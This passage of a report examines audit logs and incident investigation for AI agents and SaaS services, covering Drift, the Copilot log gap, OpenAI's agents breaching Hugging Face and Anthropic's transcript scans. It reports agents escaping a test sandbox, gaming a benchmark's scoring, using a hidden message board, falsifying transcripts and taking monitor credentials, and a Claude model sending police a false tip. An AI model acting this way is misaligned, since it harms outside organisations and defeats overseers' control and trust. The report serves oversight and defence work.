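Mandiant traced the breach to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Between March and June 2025, an intruder downloaded code from the account and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the clients' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. According to the final summary, the intrusion began on 22 March, more than four months before the first known theft from a client. During that time, the evidence was in Salesloft's systems, which clients could not inspect. Curry says Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire.

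By late September, Security Boulevard was reporting a possible class action against Salesforce by almost two dozen plaintiffs, who argued that Salesforce should have better protected its platform against compromised outside applications. Salesforce maintained throughout that the fault lay in the application's connection, not in its own platform. Both can be true, since the tokens leaked from Salesloft but Salesforce decided what someone could do with only a token.

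Intruders soon used the same method to steal data through applications from Gainsight, a maker of customer-management software. In November 2025, Salesforce cancelled all tokens for Gainsight's applications and removed the applications from its marketplace, as it had done with Drift. BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances* attributes the theft to the earlier Drift breach. Okta, also a Gainsight client, says more than 200 organizations were exposed, and it again escaped because of its address limits. In June 2026, intruders used a sales-research application called Klue in the same way. Datadog Security Labs advised companies checking for the theft to search their Salesforce logs for the application's name, "Klue Battlecards".

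## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025: when the vendor writes the client's audit log

In the Drift case, comparing two companies' logs could have exposed the theft. A firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot usually has only Microsoft's logs to check, because Microsoft is both the vendor and the host platform. Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Outlook, Teams and online file storage, and Copilot is its AI assistant, which searches the firm's files and mail to answer employees' questions. To find out what Copilot has read, the firm consults an audit log that Microsoft's software writes.

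In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could read a file without leaving a proper entry in that log.

### What the log holds

According to Microsoft's documentation, the log records the user, the time and the application each time an employee uses Copilot. The entry should also list every file, email or message that Copilot accessed, with its name, location and any sensitivity label (a tag applied by the client, such as "confidential"). Other fields identify the agent and the model version, which Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have. The log also flags files in which Microsoft detected hidden malicious instructions.

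Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately limited the audit log to metadata. Microsoft keeps the prompts and answers in the user's mailbox, where the client can search them with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting legal evidence. An investigator may still not see the text, which Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, attributes to the client's settings, the investigator's permissions, or gaps that Microsoft documents as normal.

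Clients use the log to investigate security incidents and to meet legal duties. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman's account of the case, gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. It also mentions lawsuits in which the log is important evidence, and companies that rely on it to satisfy parts of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In all these uses, an investigator who finds no record of anyone opening a file will usually conclude that nobody opened it.

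The log shows an ordinary file access when a person opens a document directly, but a Copilot entry instead when Copilot reads it for them. Korman considers this correct, since the person never opened the file. However, if the Copilot entry lacks the file's name, no second entry supplies it.

### The gap

On 4 July, while testing a feature that Pistachio was developing, Korman noticed by chance that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had read the file. Korman describes the log as empty in these cases, but *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, an Office 365 for IT Pros article for administrators, describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the article is right, the client could still see when an employee had used Copilot, but not which file it had read.

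The gap kept permitted reading out of the audit log, and an employer that suspects a departing employee wants to see that reading. The gap gave no one access to forbidden documents, because Copilot can read only what the signed-in user may read. It could occur by accident, and a user who knew about it could also cause it on purpose.

Korman concludes that any organization with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect log. That may be true, but the evidence is one tester's experience, and nobody has published a measurement of how often the gap occurred in normal use. heise online's *AI assistant*, a German news report, calls the logs falsified. "Incomplete" would be more accurate, although an incomplete log can mislead an investigator just as badly.

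Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem to Microsoft a year earlier and described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Anyone who followed that talk could have used the gap for the next twelve months, while most clients had no reason to doubt their logs.

### A fix without a notice

Microsoft began reproducing the fault on 7 July, and by 10 July Korman saw that Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that Pistachio could publish the finding on 18 August. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot shortly after the fix and found that the audit log entries now listed the files.

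Korman had asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a known flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers need to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy. According to heise online, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". Korman concedes that this reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

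In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers. Korman objected that companies relying on the log for legal compliance or investigations needed to know that it might be incomplete. His account is the only source for these exchanges, and it includes no separate reason for Microsoft's decision.

Korman's objection is persuasive. It makes sense to ask whether customers must act when the flaw is an ordinary one, because the danger mostly ends once the vendor fixes it, but a fault in a log can still mislead people about the past after the fix. None of the published accounts mentions Microsoft restoring the missing file names, so a client that had cleared an employee in June 2025 because the log showed no access had good reason to recheck. The text of Copilot's answers may still have been in the employee's mailbox, where the client could search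 for it, but only if it knew the log was unreliable.

Microsoft has warned customers about missing logs before. In September 2024, a bug in its internal monitoring software caused the loss of some security logs from several products over more than two weeks. Microsoft said it had contacted every affected customer, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Perhaps it could not identify the customers affected in the Copilot case, but it could still have sent a general notice to every organization with Copilot licences.

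A similar fault soon appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative event that Microsoft had documented as logged were missing from the log. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it by October 2025. Datadog later found that two of the four were being logged inconsistently, but Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce this.

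### The 2023 email theft and the dispute over paid logs

An earlier dispute about Microsoft's logs was over their price. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens that Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, accepted as genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents, describes how the intrusion was discovered in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

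The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, on 15 June. Its security team had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The rule raised several alerts the next day. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. By then the group had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. Microsoft later identified the other 21 organizations. The board criticizes Microsoft for failing to detect the stolen key itself and relying on a customer to notice.

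The State Department had that log only because it paid for a premium licence. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the theft. Even an excellent security team could have missed it if the client had a cheaper licence.

CISA had spent about a year pressing Microsoft to include more logs in its basic licences when the two announced in July 2023 that customers would get them at no extra charge (CISA, 2023). According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, the standard tier would gain detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log, and would keep logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The rollout was to begin that September. Federal agencies outside a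 pilot group waited about six months longer, according to CISA, which then extended the logs to every agency regardless of licence. In its 2024 review, the board recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum set of audit logs at no extra charge.

That dispute is over, and the log that exposed the theft no longer requires a premium licence. The Copilot gap is harder for a client to deal with than the 2023 one, when a client could buy the missing record. In 2025 Microsoft's software left the file's name out of the log entry, and a more expensive licence would presumably not have restored it.

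### What the agent logs include now

Microsoft includes the basic Copilot log in its standard audit service and turns it on automatically when the client has auditing enabled. Since late 2025 it has also logged administrators' changes to Copilot agents by default, as Microsoft (2025) announced. It keeps these administrative entries for up to 180 days, or up to 365 days for clients with the more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026).

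Microsoft charges extra for many of the tools for acting on the logs. It sells them as Agent 365, a product for managing a client's agents, including some from other vendors. The table combines Microsoft's documentation with its mid-2026 answers to licensing questions.

| Record or function | Price |
|---|---|
| Copilot conversations (metadata and files accessed) | Included |
| Administrators' changes to Copilot agents | Included |
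| List of the client's agents, basic usage figures, power to block an agent | Included |
| Use of AI applications from other companies | Extra, by number of records; off until the client turns it on |
| Advanced usage figures, threat detection, tools for investigating threats | Agent 365, at $15 per user per month |
| "Audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity" | Listed as both included and extra |

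The contradiction in the last row comes from Microsoft's own list and remained in the August version (Microsoft, 2026). The two entries may refer to different levels of detail, but the list does not explain the difference. The small print says that the page is not the client's agreement and that the agreement prevails if they conflict. A client that expects to need these logs should therefore check its contract and try searching them before an incident.

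A large company also has to pay for more than the $15 licence, because it must already have the E5 licence or two separate security packages before it can buy Agent 365. Microsoft sells Agent 365 licences for people, not agents, and an agent tied to an unlicensed user is not entitled to the paid protections. So a company that buys licences for half its staff may have agents that nobody is watching for threats, although the log still records their basic activity.

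According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log for Agent 365 agents covers their exchanges with people, tools and other agents. But eDiscovery supports only their exchanges with people. An investigator might therefore be able to see that an agent had called a tool, but not to use eDiscovery to find what it had sent.

### What a client can check

The simplest check is to have Copilot read a harmless test file and then look for the entry in the audit log. Korman found the gap in much this way, and Office 365 for IT Pros used the same method to check the fix. A client should repeat the test from time to time, because Microsoft can change Copilot without the client installing anything. A successful test is still limited evidence that the log works. During the year between Bargury's talk and the fix, Copilot logged ordinary requests correctly, so a client that tested only those would have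 missed the gap.

A client can also compare the audit log with Copilot's records in employees' mailboxes, or with the history that the client's own programs can retrieve from Microsoft. Office 365 for IT Pros describes both. These records come from Microsoft too, but a fault in one may not affect the others. A large company could automate the comparison and investigate any conversation whose answer discusses a document that the audit entry does not list. A small company would probably make the comparison only after something went wrong.

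Many clients copy the audit log into their own systems. This protects the entries from expiring after 180 days and from anyone who later gains control of the Microsoft account, but the copy still lacks any file name that Microsoft's software didn't record.

Independent evidence exists mainly when an agent acts outside Microsoft's systems. If an agent built in Copilot Studio changes a customer record in Salesforce, Salesforce's log should show the change whatever Microsoft's log contains. When Copilot reads a file stored in Microsoft 365, no other host platform is involved, so the client has to trust that the log lists every file Copilot read. The client must rely on separate terms for what the model provider may store. It also has to trust Microsoft to report faults in the log, and in this case Microsoft chose not to.

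## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: two firms investigate one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not working for any client, and Hugging Face had not agreed to let them in. This report includes the incident because both firms published how they detected it and how they discovered that they were investigating the same events.

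According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents got out of their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was therefore both the model provider and the operator of the agents. Hugging Face was like a host platform, since it could tell from its logs what the agents did to its systems but not why.

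### How the two firms made the match

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads to ExploitGym; the test continues |
| 5–7 July | | A second alert; repairs; tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents reach its production systems | No alert about Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, operator unknown | |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, about its own data |
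| 19 July | | A third alert; staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials and makes contact |
| 21 July | | Discloses its agents' part |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on a Thursday, after detecting the intrusion earlier that week. By then it had fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected credentials, rebuilt the damaged machines and reported the incident to law enforcement. It knew that the intruder was a system of autonomous agents, but not which model they used or who was running them.

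OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, not yet suspecting its own agents. As a customer, it wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data.

On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on an internal service. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. On Monday they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at Organization 1.

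The credentials alone suggested a link but didn't prove one, since two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. The server name and the shared account made a coincidence very unlikely.

Hugging Face therefore had a clue pointing to OpenAI in its own records, perhaps even before it published its disclosure. An outsider might not recognize an internal server name, but OpenAI probably would have recognized it immediately. Unlike Google's report on the Drift thefts, the disclosure did not list addresses, accounts or server names that other companies could look up in their own logs. A firm may have good reasons to keep such a list private during an investigation, but Hugging Face could still have sent one to a customer that asked on 17 July, if it had the server name by then. That might have saved three days. The firms eventually connected the incident to OpenAI through direct contact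 about stolen credentials, without any formal procedure for tracing an unknown agent to its operator.

### What Hugging Face learned from its own logs

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion from several signals that the system had linked. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that no responder received the first signals until someone came to work.

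The log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to read it all, put the events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first sent parts of the log to commercial AI models for this analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own servers, so the log and the credentials in it stayed inside the company during the second analysis.

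Hugging Face does not blame the safeguards, which cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and it reported its experience to the providers. It advises other firms to choose and test a model of their own before an incident. That is good advice for a technology company with suitable hardware, but a small wholesaler is unlikely to follow it.

The reconstruction covered the intruder's actions but could not establish who was behind them. Hugging Face guessed correctly that the agents' software came from security research. It also supposed that the agents ran either on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or on an open-weight model without safeguards, but OpenAI had switched the safeguards off itself for the test. The agents' purpose was even harder to guess, because no log at Hugging Face could have shown it. Outside reviewers who later read the agents' reasoning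 concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored.

OpenAI's report also describes a larger loss than Hugging Face first disclosed. Hugging Face had mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face may have found this on its own, since it was still assessing the damage on 16 July.

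### The alerts that OpenAI had already received

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. OpenAI did not detect that part of its agents' activity until the credentials turned up. Its alert of 19 July concerned actions against its own infrastructure, which had played no part in the intrusion. If the agents had not acted against OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have continued to see itself only as a concerned Hugging Face customer.

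It had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. The alert of 27 June led investigators to the message board and to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials and made repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

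OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The monitoring did produce alerts, and people looked into them, but those people either did not know the full situation or did not think it serious enough to interrupt the work.

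Stopping the agents was also slow. On 19 July, OpenAI took the first steps to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time the agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. Hugging Face could only close its own systems to the agents. The intrusion may have ended for other reasons, because by 12 July many of the agents had reached the end of their runs and the rest were finding little of use.

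OpenAI has since extended a system in which AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This improves on the response on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

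OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the system against an incident it already understands. A 30-minute limit suits an intrusion that takes days to develop, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent needed nine seconds.

The plan also includes a promise to settle who decides whether to notify affected outsiders "where appropriate". That still leaves OpenAI to judge when to notify a firm such as Hugging Face.

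### The terms of the outside review

Hugging Face had no contract that entitled it to inspect OpenAI's records of the agents. OpenAI did give three outside researchers access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work and its limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment for the work.

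The agreement, reached on 29 July, set seven questions for the researchers. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers therefore could not assess the decisions to let the tests continue after 27 June and 5 July, which an affected firm may most want an outsider to examine. OpenAI did have the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

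The reviewers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. For that visit, OpenAI gave them part of a set of about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and could question OpenAI's researchers, nine of whom they interviewed in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model.

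Wijk and colleagues say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report significantly.

They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had small gaps, so the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity. A client could check a vendor similarly by choosing a hundred changes from its own system's log and asking the vendor for the record behind each.

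The transcripts were not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious trials, but they could not exclude subtler ones. The reviewers' two main sources both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's log would have been a valuable check because it contained traces of the agents' activity that OpenAI did not record or control.

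Many transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They estimate that they spent about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. But Sol was one of the two models involved in the intrusion. It made errors that the reviewers took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The reviewers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk.

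OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made edits in response. One acknowledged redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

These terms gave OpenAI, the firm under review, a great deal of control. It had agreed the questions in advance, it supplied the evidence, and it could remove material from the review. The reviewers respond partly by disclosing all of this. They state at the top of the review that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they had kept the right to say so if it had. They also call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and consider it very valuable to involve outsiders while the operator is still investigating.

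This answer is fairly convincing on redaction, because OpenAI could not have hidden an important cut without the reviewers' agreement. It is weaker on scope, because an honest statement about redactions does not cover questions the reviewers were not allowed to ask.

METR had already published an outline of what such an investigation could cover. Three of its topics are missing here: whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The first immediately matters to any company that might be affected next. To answer all three, outsiders would probably need training records, transcripts from well before and after the incident, and the ability to run the model themselves.

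### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

An operator can also look for incidents that nobody outside has reported. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January. The first scan had missed a group of tests with internet access, and staff found this case in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

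Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. All four involved tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, though in the January case at least six months passed first.

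A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on outside websites. For example, Claude had submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on paid data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It named none of the organizations, partly at their request.

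On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and reached a page about the homicide with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

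Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was 81 days old when the police heard about it, though Bot Mutiny puts the delay at two months.

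The police were unlikely to find the problem on their own. They had only a vague message that any member of the public might have sent, and it was already in their spam folder. Hugging Face had a better chance because its intruder left thousands of suspicious events. When an agent's action is small and resembles ordinary human behaviour, the affected organization depends on the operator to search the agent's transcripts and share what it finds.

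Anthropic has also begun to check some actions before they happen. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might well have missed the police tip, because that task was supposed to use real websites. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This would be much harder for a vendor to do with agents it has already sold, since many clients buy them to work on real websites.

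## Data retention terms: what a model provider may keep and read

Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of its own transcripts for unauthorized access because it had stored them. When an agent works for a business client, the model provider may have much less to search. The amount depends on the provider's data retention terms and on whether the account holder has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after processing them.

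The client often doesn't hold the account with the model provider. In the invoice example, the vendor calls the model and accepts the model provider's terms, so the wholesaler has to ask the vendor what happens to its emails. Even with zero data retention (ZDR) at the model provider, the vendor can keep its own log of the same text.

### Live checks and stored records

A provider can look for misuse while it processes a request or afterwards. During processing, automatic filters check the text and can block it. Microsoft, for example, runs such filters on prompts and answers in its Azure cloud. The filters need no stored copy, so they also work under zero data retention (ZDR). After processing, programs or people can examine stored records and compare one request with thousands of others.

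A live filter works best on a request that is dangerous by itself, such as one for working malware. Harm spread over many sessions is much harder to catch this way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The one that succeeds may look suspicious only when seen alongside the others. Stolen credentials pose a similar problem, since a thief's requests can resemble the client's own until somebody notices a change in the pattern.

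OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. A live filter might catch this if the order to stop and the later action appear in the same request, as they often do because an agent's software usually resends the earlier conversation with each call. The filter would probably miss an agent that had already handed the work to a second session.

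These checks are mainly for catching people who misuse a model, but many clients worry more about the agent's mistakes. A miscopied account number violates no usage policy, so neither kind of check is likely to flag it. Fraud can also be hard to detect this way. If a fraudster sent the invoice agent one forged letter a week, each giving new bank details for a different supplier, every request would look like ordinary bookkeeping. Three months of records might show twelve suppliers moving to the same bank. A model provider that keeps records for 30 days would have only about four of those changes, and little reason to look for them. The wholesaler or the vendor is much better placed to find the pattern.

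The model provider's copy is more useful once somebody has noticed a problem. If the agent used the wrong account number, the copy shows whether the model produced that number or the vendor's software changed it afterwards. Under zero data retention (ZDR), investigators can check this only in the vendor's log, and the vendor has an interest in what they find.

### The terms of four services

The table compares the terms for business clients using ordinary models. OpenAI's terms are as of 6 November 2026, and those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* are as of 4 December. Microsoft's Azure terms, last changed in October 2025, cover the models that Microsoft hosts itself, including OpenAI's. Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs models from many companies. Its terms, from November 2026, are in AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

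| Service | Stored by default | Who may read it | Under ZDR or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, responses and data derived from them, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI, to enforce its policies and reduce harmful use | No prompts or responses, except images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic's API | Prompts and outputs, for at most 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automatic flag | No prompts or outputs, except flagged content (up to two years) and anything the law requires |
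| Azure | Prompts and outputs for possible human review, for up to 30 days | Authorized Microsoft staff, after a flag or as part of a suspicious pattern | No storage for abuse monitoring and no human review; automatic review may continue |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model: nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, for up to 30 days | AWS; for OpenAI's models, automatic systems | Nothing; AWS blocks models that require storage |

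Two of the 30-day figures are uncertain. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its technical documentation says that by default it does not keep conversations, except for its strongest models. These statements can both be true if 30 days is an upper limit, so Anthropic may have no record for a client to request after an incident. Microsoft's main page on Azure gives no period, and the 30-day figure comes from a February 2025 reply on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025).

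Even a full 30 days of retention is short for an agent whose mistakes take weeks to discover. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after 81 days, and an unpaid supplier might not complain for six weeks. EU law sets longer minimum periods for some logs.

A client usually needs the provider's approval for zero data retention (ZDR). Azure's equivalent is "modified abuse monitoring", which a client can verify by checking that the ContentLogging setting is "false". Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters, so it may know that a filter flagged a request without having the text.

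Several agent services are not eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for the client, need a stored session to continue their work, and the transcripts remain until the client deletes them. The older form of ZDR does cover clients that host these agents themselves. OpenAI also lists its agents service as ineligible and keeps that service's working data until it is deleted. This retention is inconvenient for a client with strict confidentiality rules, but it gives an investigator a record that may last longer than 30 days.

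A developer can also use a feature that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing. Anthropic warns clients with ZDR not to rely on its software to block features that store data, such as running code in Anthropic's containers. A request to use one goes through, and Anthropic keeps the data under that feature's rules. Data that an agent sends to an outside tool falls under the tool owner's terms.

### The 2026 rule for Anthropic's strongest models

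On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required every business using them to accept at least 30 days of data retention, including those with zero data retention (ZDR). It has since extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2. The rule applies on every platform that sells these models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* list. Older and weaker models remain available under the previous terms.

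Anthropic argues that stronger models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and that the worst misuse involves many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in the preceding months, including thefts of business clients' credentials. It gives no figures, so an outsider cannot judge how often detection depended on the 30 days of records. The basic argument for retention is still sound, because a provider cannot compare a new request with earlier ones it has deleted.

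Many clients found the rule hard to accept. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relays a Reuters report that Microsoft, which sells Fable 5 through its cloud, limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the terms. Regulated firms told Anthropic that rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. When another company stores such data, these firms have to notify their own customers and change contracts. A stored copy can also be stolen. The support cases that the Drift intruder copied from Cloudflare contained customers' access tokens, and an agent's prompts can easily contain the same kind of secret.

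In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The client keeps the records on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the client has. Automated systems search the records for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity but does not see the text. The client receives the full alert and may choose to share more.

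Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud account, where Anthropic's automatic systems analyze a rolling window of them. The systems send flags to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the content.

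Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. The title overstates the change, because the 30-day rule still applies to ordinary business clients. Eligible clients may use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their internal applications until they move to the new system, but on Bedrock this option ends on 31 December 2026. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and clients after written notice. It may then either store the content in encrypted form without routine human review, or keep and read what its filters flag where this is needed to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

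For a large bank, storing the records itself is a good compromise, because it has staff cleared to read the flags and the evidence survives for an investigation. A small wholesaler may have nobody who can tell whether unusual activity comes from a stolen credential or a busy week, and if it loses the records, the model provider has no copy. It is also unclear how well the new systems can find an attacker who uses many clients' accounts, as the Drift intruder did. Both companies promise to detect patterns across accounts, but neither said in its announcement whether that includes different clients' accounts.

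### When a cloud platform sells the model

A model's maker may not see a client's data if the client buys the model through a cloud platform instead of directly from the maker. On Bedrock, AWS runs each maker's models in accounts that the maker cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore does not see what a Bedrock client asks Claude.

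The Fable rule briefly threatened this separation because, at the June launch, AWS required clients to opt into data sharing before they could use Fable 5. Security analysts at Securosis complained that AWS, the neutral broker, had become "a passthrough". AWS now keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days inside its own systems, carries out any human review itself and shares nothing with Anthropic. Its two pages on the arrangement differ on whether AWS staff may review any request or only flagged ones.

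This protects confidentiality, but the model's maker can't notice that one attacker is using its model through several Bedrock clients, or that a new version has begun to misread account numbers. AWS can look across its clients, but it did not train the model and may be less able to explain its behaviour. If a model doesn't require retention, AWS may store nothing either. The only records are then those the client or vendor keeps, and Bedrock's log of full requests and responses is off by default.

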